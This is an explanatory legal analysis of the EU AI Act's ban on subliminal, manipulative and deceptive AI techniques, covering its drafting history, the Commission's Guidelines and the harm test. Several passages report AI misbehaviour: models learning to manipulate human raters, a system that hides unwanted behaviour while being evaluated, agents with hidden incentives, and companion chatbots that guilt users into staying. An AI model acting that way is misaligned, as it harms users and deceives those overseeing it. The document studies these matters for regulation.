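# The EU AI Act's ban on subliminal, manipulative or deceptive AI techniques

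## What does the ban say, and how was its wording arrived at?

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It is the first in a list of prohibited practices that also includes social scoring and the untargeted scraping of face images from the internet. The Act does not define several of the ban's key terms, including "manipulative" and "significant harm".

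The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by risk. Article 5 prohibits the highest category, practices that the legislators considered incompatible with fundamental rights. High-risk systems, such as those for credit scoring, come next, and companies may sell them if they meet detailed requirements. Some other systems, such as chatbots, carry transparency duties, and the Act leaves the rest to voluntary codes. Two roles matter for the ban, provider and deployer. The adopted text, published by the Council of the European Union in 2024, defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is whoever uses a system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A shop that runs a chatbot bought from a software firm is a deployer; a firm that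 builds a chatbot and also uses it is both. Recital 29 explains the ban. It is one of 180 recitals, numbered paragraphs in the preamble that explain the articles but create no duties themselves.

Much of the ban's practical meaning comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), usually called the Guidelines. The Commission, the EU's executive, published them on 4 February 2025, two days after the ban began to apply. At that point, the Commission had approved the draft but not formally adopted it, as the law firm DLA Piper (2025) noted. The Guidelines have been available in all official EU languages since 29 July 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.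 The Commission also describes its examples as indicative and says each real case needs its own assessment.

### The parts of the ban

According to the Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only when four conditions are all met. First, someone must place an AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. Second, the system must deploy what *Article 5* calls "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Third, these techniques must be intended to materially distort how people behave, individually or as a group, or have that effect. Fourth, the distortion must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it.

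Under the article, distortion means appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The article also covers harm to "another person or group of persons", so the ban could apply to a chatbot that talks its user into violence against someone else.

The ban applies only when all of its conditions are met, so it doesn't cover a good deal of bad conduct. It doesn't cover a sales bot that lies about itself but does its customers little harm. It also doesn't cover a medical chatbot that injures someone through an unintentional error, because an error is not a manipulative technique.

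Recital 29 adds several points that are not obvious from the article. The ban can apply even if the provider or deployer did not intend the harm, provided the harm results from the manipulative practice. The harm may build up over time. The ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, such as psychological therapy given with explicit consent, and common and legitimate commercial practices such as lawful advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A court can use a recital to interpret the article, but the recital has less legal force than the article itself.

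The neighbouring prohibition, Article 5(1)(b), is easy to confuse with the ban. It covers AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the ban, it requires distortion and significant harm, but it does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. In the regulator's examples, a chatbot that promotes self-harm to its users falls under the ban, while an AI toy that urges children to complete dangerous challenges falls under Article 5(1)(b). In its 2023 position, Parliament wanted Article 5(1)(b) to cover "known or predicted personality traits" as well, but the final text dropped this. An adult whom a system targets because it has inferred that they are impulsive or lonely must therefore normally rely on the ban, which also requires one of the listed techniques.

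### Who and what it covers

The ban applies along the whole supply chain. Placing a system on the market includes offering access through a cloud service or programming interface, whether paid or free. A provider outside the EU is covered if it supplies its system in the EU or if people in the EU receive the output. In its Guidelines, the European Commission interprets "use" to include any misuse of a system, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it. A deployer who uses a harmless product to manipulate people can therefore break the law even if its provider has not.

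General-purpose chatbots are covered. The Commission believes providers must not release systems that are reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited manner or to lend themselves directly to prohibited use. Before release, it expects providers to take measures in proportion to the risk: safe design, technical safeguards, restrictions on use, controls for the user, and terms of use that exclude prohibited practices. It also expects deployers not to bypass those safeguards. None of this appears in the wording of the ban, and a provider that disagreed could dispute it in court.

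The Act exempts much free and open-source software, but under Article 2(12) in the Council of the European Union's text, the exemption does not cover systems that fall under Article 5. The ban therefore applies to someone who gives away a manipulative system under an open licence just as it does to someone who sells one.

The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, nor to systems built and put into service solely for scientific research. For example, the European Commission says a laboratory may study how people react to subliminal stimuli from an AI system. The exclusion for work before release does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and it ends when the system goes on sale.

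A private individual who uses an AI system for purely personal purposes has no deployer's duties under the Act. The exemption covers only that individual, so the system's provider is still bound. The Commission holds that criminal activity never counts as purely personal, even when the offender seeks no money from it. The Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes.

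### Five versions of the text

The ban's wording changed at nearly every stage of the EU law-making process, in which the Commission proposes a law, and the directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of the member states' governments, each amend it before negotiating a common text. The earliest version is a Commission draft that leaked in April 2021. Press and campaigners quoted it at the time, including the BBC in *Europe seeks to limit use of AI in society* and the American privacy organisation EPIC in a notice titled *Draft EU AI Regulation Would Ban Social Scoring, Limit 'High-Risk' Uses*. The best source for the three institutions' official positions is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating document of 24 November 2023 that prints them in parallel columns.

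| Version | Techniques | Intent | Kind of harm | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked draft, April 2021 | Whatever "manipulates human behaviour, opinions or decisions" | None stated; "designed or used" in a manipulative manner suffices | The person's "detriment" | The system must cause the detrimental act, opinion or decision |
| Commission proposal, 21 April 2021 | Subliminal only | "In order to" distort behaviour | Physical or psychological, to that person or another | "Likely" |
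| Council position, 6 December 2022 | Subliminal only | Objective or effect of distorting behaviour | Physical or psychological, to that person or another | "Reasonably likely" |
| Parliament position, 14 June 2023 | Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect, with "purposefully" attached to the techniques | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group | "Likely" |
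| Final text, 2024 | Subliminal, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Objective or effect, with "purposefully" attached to the techniques | Significant harm to that person, another person or a group | "Reasonably likely" |

The leaked version was the broadest, and critics immediately attacked it as vague. Daniel Leufer, a policy analyst quoted by the BBC, asked how anyone would determine what is to a person's detriment, and who would decide. Read literally, a rule against manipulating opinions could have covered a good deal of ordinary advertising and campaigning. The official proposal, which appeared about a week later, was more precise and covered far less. It dropped the reference to opinions, replaced "detriment" with physical or psychological harm, and kept only subliminal techniques. The Commission had probably already revised the leaked draft by the time it was criticised, since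 a week is a short time for public criticism to have caused all these changes.

In briefings on the ban, the Commission gave the example of an inaudible sound played in truck drivers' cabins to push them to drive longer than is safe, with AI used to find the most effective frequency. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, whose *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) was the most detailed early legal critique of the manipulation rules, thought such examples "border on the fantastical".

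### The criticism of 2021

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius started from a philosophical account of manipulation, in which the manipulator intentionally and covertly uses another person's decision-making for the manipulator's own ends by exploiting some vulnerability. The proposal also required intent and influence outside the person's awareness. But its ban depended on physical or psychological harm to an individual rather than on the manipulator's gain. The two lawyers considered this the main defect, because manipulation that was unlikely to cause such harm appeared to be allowed.

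They argued that harm can accumulate through many small influences, as when a service keeps a child engaged for months, without any single event that looks serious enough to prove. The proposal did not cover harm to a group. Its recital 16 also barred presuming intention where the distortion results from factors outside the system and beyond the control of provider or user, which seemed to exclude harm arising from how users interact with a system, such as discriminatory ratings on a dating app. Nor did the proposal settle who was responsible if one company sorted people by emotional state and another, further down the chain, used the result to hurt them.

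They objected that the words "in order to" and the recitals' references to systems "intended" to distort behaviour would in practice cover only vendors who admitted their purpose, and few would. A vendor could also sell a general-purpose system and leave the customer to configure it for manipulation. They expected the new rules to have little practical impact because EU consumer law already prohibited commercial practices that materially distort consumers' economic behaviour. As an alternative to a harm test, they pointed to Canadian privacy law, which limits the use of personal data to purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

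### What Council and Parliament changed

The Council's position of December 2022 replaced "in order to" with "with the objective to or the effect of", so that an authority could act on a system's effect on people without proving its maker's intent. Parliament used the same formula six months later. The Council also narrowed the ban slightly by requiring that harm be "reasonably" likely. It did not change the Commission's list of techniques or the kinds of harm covered.

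Parliament made the larger changes. It added manipulative and deceptive techniques, which extended the ban to the most common forms of manipulation by software. These are not subliminal, and include a fake human identity or a false claim of urgency. Recital 29 now refers to techniques that people may be aware of and still be unable to "control or resist". Parliament also inserted the passage on impaired decisions, which closely follows the definition of material distortion in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, and replaced "physical or psychological" harm with "significant" harm.

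That last substitution widened the ban in one respect and narrowed it in another. Financial harm, which the Commission's and Council's versions had left out, could now count, and recital 29 names financial interests. But the 2021 proposal had no severity threshold, so minor psychological harm that might have been enough under it no longer is.

Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*, a report on the political agreement of 27 April 2023, records a debate in Parliament about the word "purposeful" in the ban on manipulation. Some saw that intent might be difficult to prove, but members kept the word to avoid making the ban too broad. The choice is understandable, since almost any persuasive product affects decisions and a rule based on effect alone could have covered a great many of them. However, the Council had removed the difficulty of proving intent only for the distortion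 of behaviour, where an effect is enough. The difficulty remains for the manipulative technique, which must still be purposeful.

By 24 November 2023 the negotiators had provisionally settled the ban in Parliament's wording. The Council of the European Union's document marks the row in green, for confirmation, while most of the new prohibitions on biometrics and policing were still in red and awaited the political talks of 6 December. That draft required harm to be "likely" under the ban and "reasonably likely" under Article 5(1)(b), but the final Act uses "reasonably likely" in both. The recital on medical treatment replaced an exemption Parliament had written into the article for approved therapeutic uses with specific informed consent. Negotiators reached their deal on 9 December. According to European Sources Online's chronology, the Act was signed on 13 June 2024 and appeared in the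 Official Journal on 12 July.

The final text addresses only some of the 2021 criticism. The article fully meets the objection about groups and largely meets the one about intent. Cumulative harm appears only in recital 29, which also keeps the passage on external factors but now describes them as factors that the provider or deployer may not reasonably have been able to foresee and therefore to mitigate. This excuse is narrower than the one in the proposal, because a company that could foresee how its users would interact with its system will find it harder to rely on. The general-purpose loophole is closed mainly by the Guidelines, which are not binding. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had thought the harm requirement was the worst problem, but the legislators kept it, raised the threshold and did not adopt the reasonable-person test.

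The wording of the ban has not changed since 2024. The Commission must review the list of prohibitions every year. The first review, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), found that most of the member states consulted saw no need for amendment, chiefly because there was so little experience to judge by. Two months later, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended Article 5, but only to add prohibitions on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to a law firm's summary from July 2026, Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The new rules differ noticeably from the 2024 drafting in that their recitals extend the prohibition, for providers, to systems where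 such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome and adequate safeguards are missing, so nobody has to show that the provider acted purposefully.

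## What counts as a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique?

The ban covers three kinds of technique, "subliminal", "purposefully manipulative" and "deceptive", but the Act does not define these terms. The European Commission's Guidelines give a working definition of each, and scholars proposed their own while the law was being negotiated. The terms overlap, but it matters which one a technique falls under, because the word "purposefully" does not apply to all of them.

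### Subliminal techniques

*What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) sets out a narrow and a broad meaning of the term. The narrow one comes from psychology, which distinguishes two thresholds. A stimulus above the objective threshold is strong enough to affect behaviour, and if it is also above the subjective threshold, the person is aware of having perceived it. A subliminal stimulus lies between the two, and a technique is subliminal in the narrow sense if it works through such a stimulus. In one experiment, a car seat and seatbelt vibrated to tell drivers how much energy they were using. The drivers drove more economically, even those who reported no awareness of the vibrations.

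Under the broad definition, a technique is subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, how the influence works, or its effects on their decisions, values or beliefs. Any one of these is enough. Someone who reads every word of an advertisement may therefore still be the target of a subliminal technique if they do not know that a model chose the wording to suit their personality. Bermúdez and colleagues cite a Facebook experiment in which advertisements matched to users' predicted personality led to 50% more purchases, though other researchers have questioned its method. Huawei funded their paper, which offers ethical guidance to designers rather than a test of legal compliance.

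The European Commission leans towards the broad definition. Its Guidelines refer to the same three kinds of unawareness, in which a person doesn't notice the influence, how it works, or its effects. The examples include classic cases, such as images that flash past too quickly to register, speech masked by other sound, faint touch, and pictures hidden inside other pictures. But they also include two techniques that could affect a user who sees everything on the screen. One is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to one thing so that the user misses another. The other is "temporal manipulation", in which it alters the user's sense of time and makes them impatient or dependent.

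The legal argument for the broad definition has weakened since 2023. Bermúdez and colleagues worked from the Council's 2022 text, which covered only subliminal techniques, so they needed a broad definition to include other kinds of manipulation. They relied on a recital about "other subliminal techniques" that people cannot control or resist. In the adopted Act, recital 29 refers instead to "other manipulative or deceptive techniques". García Majado, in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, says these terms were added because manipulation also works on what people can perceive. If the new terms cover perceptible manipulation, a broad definition of "subliminal" is no longer needed to include it.

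Some scholars still prefer the wide meaning. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, adopted it when commenting on Parliament's text, which already contained all three terms. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, counts deepfakes, advertising based on psychological profiles and amplification by bots as subliminal methods. The wide meaning would make a regulator's case easier to prove. "Purposefully" does not qualify "subliminal", so an authority that classified a practice as subliminal would not have to show purpose. A company would object that this makes "purposefully" largely redundant.

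### The evidence on unseen stimuli

Popular belief in subliminal advertising goes back to 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary announced that messages flashed during a film had raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola. He later admitted fabricating the data, according to *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, a 2015 study of subliminal advertising. *A Meta-Analysis of Consumer Choice and Subliminal Advertising*, Trappey's 1996 review of the experiments that followed, found a correlation of 0.0585 between subliminal advertising and consumer choice, which accounts for about 0.3% of the variation in what people choose. Trappey compared this with the effect of aspirin on heart attacks, which is also small. Small effects can matter across millions of people, but the ban applies only when a technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to decide.

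Later findings are mixed. In one experiment, described in *Subliminal Word Processing*, thirsty people chose a soft drink over water more often after a subliminal prime for the soft drink. The largest recent review, *Priming Behavior* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2023), combined 351 studies and found a moderate effect on behaviour of 0.37 standard deviations. However, it pooled visible primes with unseen ones, so this figure does not isolate the effect of unseen primes. Participants in such experiments may also be more aware of the primes than assumed. *The Conscious Side of 'Subliminal' Linguistic Priming* (Hernández-Gutiérrez, Sorrel and colleagues, 2025) found that people detected supposedly subliminal words more often than chance. That study tested language processing, not persuasion, but persuasion experiments could have the same flaw.

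A ban that covered only unseen stimuli would therefore forbid something that probably seldom changes an important decision. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann, in *Regulating AI*, found no concrete evidence that AI had yet exploited subliminal techniques, and noted that some researchers wanted to drop the word "subliminal" from Article 5. They thought AI might make such techniques more effective by fitting the length of a flash to each person's threshold of perception and testing hidden cues at scale, but nobody has shown this.

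Visible text is a more likely danger than hidden stimuli. Replicability-Index's *Is Subliminal Manipulation Really the Threat?* (2026), a post on a blog about the reliability of psychological research, argues that an AI negotiator has little need of hidden stimuli when it can learn which arguments appeal to a particular person, flatter that person and create urgency. Some experimental evidence supports this. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which AI agents with hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs, at least in the short term, during everyday conversations about advice. The users could read every message but did not know what the agent was trying to achieve.

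### Purposefully manipulative techniques

The European Commission considers a technique purposefully manipulative if its design or objective aim is to influence, alter or control behaviour in a way that undermines a person's autonomy. These techniques typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological weaknesses or a person's circumstances. The Guidelines' examples are background sounds that increase a user's anxiety and highly persuasive messages that a system tailors to someone's personal data.

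Under recital 29, the ban does not require that anyone intended the harm. The Commission goes further and holds that the ban applies even when no human intended the manipulation, because the system itself may deploy the technique. According to the Commission, a model may learn to manipulate from training data that contains many instances of manipulation, or through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training rewards the ones they prefer. A model can sometimes win approval by manipulating the judges. Manipulation that is "merely incidental" falls outside the ban, as long as the provider has taken appropriate precautions where significant harm is reasonably likely.

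Whether this fits the word "purposefully" depends on what purpose means for a machine. The Guidelines cite *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which analyses manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so increases its reward in training. It has intent if an observer can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This definition of intent concerns behaviour and doesn't require consciousness, and it does not relieve designers of responsibility. The intent criterion separates systematic patterns from accidents. A system that is still trying out actions might once do something covert and harmful that its reward happens to favour, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as manipulation.

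On their account, a system can act purposefully even if its maker did not mean it to, as when a chatbot regularly plays on people's emotions to win their approval. The case of manipulative training data fits less well, since a model that reproduces manipulative phrases from novels and websites may only be imitating them. The Commission's exception for incidental manipulation also departs from their analysis because it depends partly on the provider's precautions. If a system manipulates someone by pure chance, the provider's carelessness does not make the technique purposeful.

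Intent would be difficult to prove in any case. Franklin and colleagues use a test under which an AI system intends an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead to it, and benefits from it. Carroll and colleagues point out that such criteria are hard to check without access to the system's internal model of the world, which is seldom explicit in language models. An authority would probably have to test a system repeatedly and show that the manipulation recurs whenever it benefits the system.

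Legal commentary has largely accepted the Commission's reading. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, lists as a key takeaway that the prohibition applies even without intention to manipulate. That is a fair summary of the Guidelines, but a court might not agree with them. Parliament had kept "purposeful" as a limit on the ban. The Commission also says that the prohibitions in Article 5 should be interpreted narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines, and a provider could quote that against the Commission's own account of unintended manipulation. The best answer to the provider is that if only human purpose counted, a company could escape the ban by training a system for engagement or sales and never asking how it achieved them.

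### Deceptive techniques

Zhong and colleagues distinguish manipulation, which distorts how a person reaches a judgement, from deception, which gives the person false information to judge by. The European Commission defines deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the objective or the effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. Including "misleading" is useful because a true statement can also deceive. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, someone talks about real plane crashes to keep another person from boarding a flight.

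A chatbot that uses a synthetic voice to impersonate a relative and defraud someone is clearly deceptive. A language model can also mislead users by hallucinating, or inventing facts, but the European Commission's Guidelines usually exclude hallucination because the falsehood is incidental and current generative AI cannot entirely avoid it. The exclusion is strongest if the provider has told users about the system's limitations and built in safeguards, and if the system is neither intended nor used for sensitive areas such as health, education or elections. The provider of a medical chatbot therefore cannot rely on this exclusion, though it can still argue that an error is not a technique.

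That argument is stronger than the Commission's own. Under the Guidelines' definition, a deceptive effect is enough, and a hallucination that someone believes has that effect. But it lacks a method. Bermúdez and colleagues describe a technique as a procedure that predictably produces a certain result, which an occasional mistake does not. According to Carroll and colleagues, writers on deception also broadly agree that deceivers intend to create beliefs they consider false. The Act's wording may also support requiring intent, since "purposefully" in "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" can modify both adjectives, although the Commission applies it only to "manipulative".

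As with manipulation, the European Commission includes deception that a system learns by itself. Its example is a system that detects when it is being evaluated, suspends its unwanted behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Franklin and colleagues use the same example, and define deception to include false impressions about a system's goals, capabilities or knowledge. The behaviour is deceptive, but it fits the ban poorly because it deceives the testers. An authority would probably have to show that the testers approved a system they would otherwise have held back, and that its release was likely to cause significant harm.

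The European Commission considers that visible labels on chatbots and deepfakes reduce the risk of deception, but says that a labelled deepfake could still fall under the ban if it distorts behaviour and meets the other conditions.

### Manipulation and lawful persuasion

The ban does not cover what the Guidelines call lawful persuasion. The European Commission distinguishes it from manipulation by looking at how open the influence is, whose interests it serves, whether the person consents, and whether the practice complies with other law. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but the system should explain its aims and how it works, and provide accurate information. Complying with data protection law, for instance, makes a practice more likely to be lawful persuasion but does not guarantee it.

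In one of the Guidelines' examples, a system uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language. The Commission does not consider it manipulative if it operates openly and users freely agree to it. This is a sensible result, but the article lists subliminal techniques separately from manipulative ones and contains no general exception for consent. Recital 29 mentions explicit consent only in connection with medical treatment. A sound that learners cannot hear is still subliminal in the narrow sense, even if they agreed to it. A better reason for allowing the system is that it does not impair an informed learner's ability to decide and is unlikely to cause significant harm.

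In another example, an advertising system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy. This meets all of the Commission's criteria for manipulation because it is hidden, works against consumers, lacks their consent, and would be hard to reconcile with data protection law. The Commission contrasts it with a system that analyses customers' emotions with their knowledge in order to support them better, though both may use the same technology. But the pricing system does not automatically break the ban, since a shopper who pays slightly too much has not suffered significant harm.

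The criteria sometimes conflict. Franklin and colleagues note that people often know when someone is manipulating them, as with a guilt trip, so secrecy is only a rough guide. Carroll and colleagues would classify influence as coercion if the person notices it but does not accept it, whereas recital 29 brings some of this influence within the ban. The criterion of interests is also only a rough guide. The Commission says persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, but most advertisers pursue their own profit, and the Act accepts lawful advertising as legitimate.

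The Guidelines are least consistent on personalised advertising. The European Commission says that using AI to match adverts to people's preferences is not inherently manipulative. But under its definition, influence can be subliminal if the person is unaware of how it works, and few people know how these systems select the adverts they see. Taken literally, that definition would cover much of the online advertising that the Commission does not intend to ban.

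### A list of techniques, and a proposed amendment

Zhong and colleagues tried to make the ban easier to apply by naming specific techniques. They took three subliminal techniques from reviews of the psychological literature. For manipulation, they chose five well-known biases and mental shortcuts from behavioural economics. Policymakers use these for "nudging", which means steering people's choices by changing how options appear.

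| Technique | How it works | Example in Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tachistoscopic presentation (subliminal) | Shows words or images too briefly to notice | A tutoring program flashes the correct answer for 33 milliseconds |
| Masked stimulus (subliminal) | Hides a stimulus behind another | A reversed message plays beneath a song |
| Conceptual priming (subliminal) | Activates an idea that may then affect behaviour | Words about old age supposedly make people walk more slowly |
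| Representativeness heuristic (manipulative) | People judge likelihood by resemblance to a stereotype | A recommender shows a user with slight racist leanings ever more extreme content |
| Availability heuristic (manipulative) | People give more weight to what comes easily to mind | Food companies use sales data to keep popular unhealthy products in view |
| Anchoring effect (manipulative) | A first figure pulls later judgements towards it | A shop sets a high initial price for someone who usually buys expensive goods |
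| Status quo bias (manipulative) | People prefer to leave things as they are | Uber's system lines up a driver's next ride before the current one ends |
| Social conformity (manipulative) | People follow the group | Several AI systems repeat the same false news |

The list is more useful for designers than for courts. Conceptual priming is not clearly subliminal, because participants in the old-age experiment could see the words. Other researchers also failed to reproduce the result. The five manipulative techniques are also common in lawful persuasion. House sellers use anchoring when they name a high price, and health campaigns use vivid stories to encourage vaccination. Zhong and colleagues accept that nudging can be ethical, but would require AI developers to tell users about it and obtain their consent.

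Zhong and colleagues also wanted to change the ban itself. Commenting on Parliament's 2023 text, they argued that the words "deploys" and "purposefully" might exempt developers who said they had triggered people's biases unintentionally. They proposed that the ban cover a system that "invokes" manipulative or deceptive techniques, and that developers be required to audit systems before sale and monitor them afterwards. The legislators kept "purposefully", but the Commission's interpretation of unintended manipulation achieves much of what they wanted.

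### The case for a broad reading and for a narrow one

Supporters of a broad reading argue from autonomy. People who do not know how a system is influencing them are less able to resist it or correct their course, whether or not they can see the stimulus. Bermúdez and colleagues also answer the objection that their definition covers too much. They argue that many AI systems, such as those that control industrial machinery, do not affect human decisions in the relevant way, and that an effect that appears only occasionally is not a technique. They add that the ban permits even subliminal techniques if they do not distort behaviour in a harmful way, so the definition alone does not determine which systems are prohibited.

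The argument for a narrow reading is that almost any AI system that interacts with people influences them, and many are useful because they do. Carroll and colleagues mention software that chooses the order of maths exercises to help pupils learn. If nearly every such system counted as using a listed technique, companies would have to rely on the conditions about distortion and harm, which authorities assess case by case. Some of the Commission's criteria would add to the uncertainty. The Future of Privacy Forum calls the test of whether a technique affects a person's values and opinions "highly subjective".

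The adopted text fits best with a narrow meaning of "subliminal" and a wider one of "manipulative". Neither word is then redundant, and the ban can still cover conversation that is visible but manipulative. However, an authority must show that such manipulation is purposeful. If a system learned it in training, the authority would need to persuade a court that a machine's consistent pursuit of an objective counts as purposeful.

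## When has a technique distorted behaviour and caused significant harm?

Besides showing that a manipulative technique was used, an authority must show that the technique was meant to distort people's behaviour or had that effect, that it led to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely to result. The European Commission also requires a plausible causal link from the technique to the distorted behaviour, and from that behaviour to the harm. The Commission does not list this link among its four conditions, but the Future of Privacy Forum counts it as a fifth.

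### Material distortion

The European Commission interprets material distortion as a substantial effect on behaviour, and the person's ability to make an informed decision must fall substantially. An informed decision requires knowledge of the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect the person's behaviour. Few users of any chatbot know how it is affecting them, so an authority that relied only on the informed-decision test could find impairment in almost every case. The requirement that the person would otherwise have decided differently limits the ban more firmly.

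The objective of distorting behaviour may belong to the provider, the deployer or the system itself, because under the Act an AI system can pursue implicit objectives that nobody programmed. This objective is separate from the "intended purpose", which is the use the provider states in its instructions and marketing. A company that designs a chatbot to exploit lonely users, for example, is unlikely to state that aim in either.

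If a technique does not have the objective of distorting behaviour, a distorting effect is enough. The Commission says the effect need not have occurred, as long as scientific knowledge and information about the system's real-life use indicate that the system can produce it. This interpretation comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, under which an authority need only show that a practice is likely to affect consumers' decisions. But the directive expressly covers practices "likely" to distort behaviour, whereas the ban uses "reasonably likely" only for harm. A provider could therefore argue that, without a distorting objective, an authority must prove that some distortion happened. The best reply is that the ban also applies to placing a system on the market, when it may not yet have users to study.

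True statements can also distort decisions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a critique of how EU law treats errors by generative AI, argues that systems whose output is accurate but misleading will very probably escape the ban. It bases this partly on the claim that the ban covers only intentional, subliminal manipulation. That reading is too narrow, because the ban also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques and can apply when the distortion is unintended. The European Commission also cites consumer case law under which accurate information can mislead because of how it is presented. The critique is stronger on harm, because subtly misleading answers may seldom do enough damage to reach the threshold of significant harm.

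### The "average" person

Some people are easier to influence than others, so an authority needs a standard person to judge by. The European Commission uses the "average consumer" from the same directive, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. The authority also takes social, cultural and linguistic factors into account. Where a system affects a group, the authority considers the average member of the targeted group, such as a typical lonely adult for a companion app aimed at lonely adults.

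An authority uses its own judgement to decide how the average consumer would typically react to a technique, and doesn't have to prove that the technique misled a certain percentage of people. The Commission advises it to draw on behavioural research. The test is meant to balance consumer protection against free trade, so a practice is not unlawful just because it misleads a few careless customers. In *Compass Banca* (2024), however, the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases may impair the average consumer's decisions, which makes it harder for a company to argue that any sensible user would not have been misled by its chatbot.

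The average-person test is less useful when a system adapts to each user, because no typical user may ever receive the message that did the damage. The Commission therefore allows authorities to assess the effect on a specific individual where the test is difficult to apply or ineffective, as with highly personalised manipulation or harm to particular vulnerable groups. It bases this on the article's reference to the behaviour of "a person". Assessing individual effects protects unusual victims better but makes the ban less predictable for providers, who can test a product on typical users but not on everyone who might react badly.

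### Significant harm

The ban covers physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. Physical harm includes damage to property. Wider social harm can add to these, but the European Commission does not list it as a separate type. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that profiling people for political targeting could affect them significantly without causing significant harm.

The Commission gives five criteria for deciding whether harm is significant.

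| Criterion | What points towards significant harm |
|---|---|
| Severity | Serious, observable effects, especially several kinds of harm in combination |
| Context and cumulative effects | An already fragile situation, or many actions whose effects add up |
| Scale and intensity | Intense effects, or a large number of people harmed |
| Vulnerability | Harm to children, older people or people with disabilities |
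| Duration and reversibility | Lasting or irreversible effects, or brief ones that occur frequently |

Bruises and temporary discomfort normally fall below the threshold. A system that encourages someone to commit violent crimes or self-harm reaches it.

The Commission drew these criteria by analogy from other EU law. The two judgments it cites, *Waddenvereniging* and *Sweetman*, concern protected natural habitats. It also cites a treaty article on environmental policy when it says that the Act's aim of "a high level of protection" calls for a comprehensive approach to harm, including indirect and systemic effects. But the Commission wants the prohibitions interpreted narrowly, because the fines are high and because violations of them interfere most with other people's freedoms.

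These two principles can lead to different results. An authority might need evidence of a serious injury to an identifiable user under a narrow reading, but could act on early signs of dependence across many users under the protective reading. One way to reconcile them is to read the listed techniques narrowly and assess the resulting harm broadly. But the Commission does not propose this, and a company facing a large fine would argue for a narrow reading of every condition.

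### Causation, foreseeability and precautions

The authority can act before anyone has suffered harm if significant harm is reasonably likely. The European Commission considers it particularly relevant whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether it took appropriate steps to prevent it. The standard is objective, so a company cannot escape the ban by saying it never thought about the risk. The Commission excludes harm from outside causes, such as when a user becomes depressed because of events in their private life that the provider knows nothing about.

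The Commission expects safeguards before a system is released, and also recommends being open about how the system works, complying with other laws and following industry standards. Safeguards should be effective and verifiable, as far as the misuse is foreseeable and the measures are feasible. Telling users that they are talking to a machine may not achieve much. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (Krook, 2025), a study of therapeutic chatbots, points to growing evidence that such labels can deepen users' trust in the system.

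If a provider's precautions work, significant harm is no longer reasonably likely and the condition is not met. A provider whose precautions fail can still argue that it did what was reasonable, but this argument has less support in the article, which contains no exception for companies that took care. The argument also weakens once reports of serious harm reach the provider, which can then hardly call further cases unforeseeable.

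### A companion chatbot, condition by condition

Suppose a company sells a companion app in the EU and trains its chatbot to prolong conversations. When users try to leave, the chatbot says it will suffer without them. One user gradually stops spending time with other people, becomes dependent on the app and develops suicidal thoughts.

Selling the app meets the first condition. The appeals to guilt probably meet the second, because they exploit users' loneliness and result from how the company trained the system. Such messages are common. For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 200 goodbyes to each of six companion apps after brief conversations written by a language model. An average of 37.4% of replies from five of the apps were emotionally manipulative. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none, so a provider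 would struggle to argue that these replies are unavoidable.

The third condition requires the authority to identify a decision that the user would not otherwise have made. Staying online for another minute is easy to observe but trivial. Withdrawing from friends matters more, but it happens over months and can have many causes. The authority would consider how the messages affect a typical user in the target group, or this particular user if the chatbot had tailored its appeals to them.

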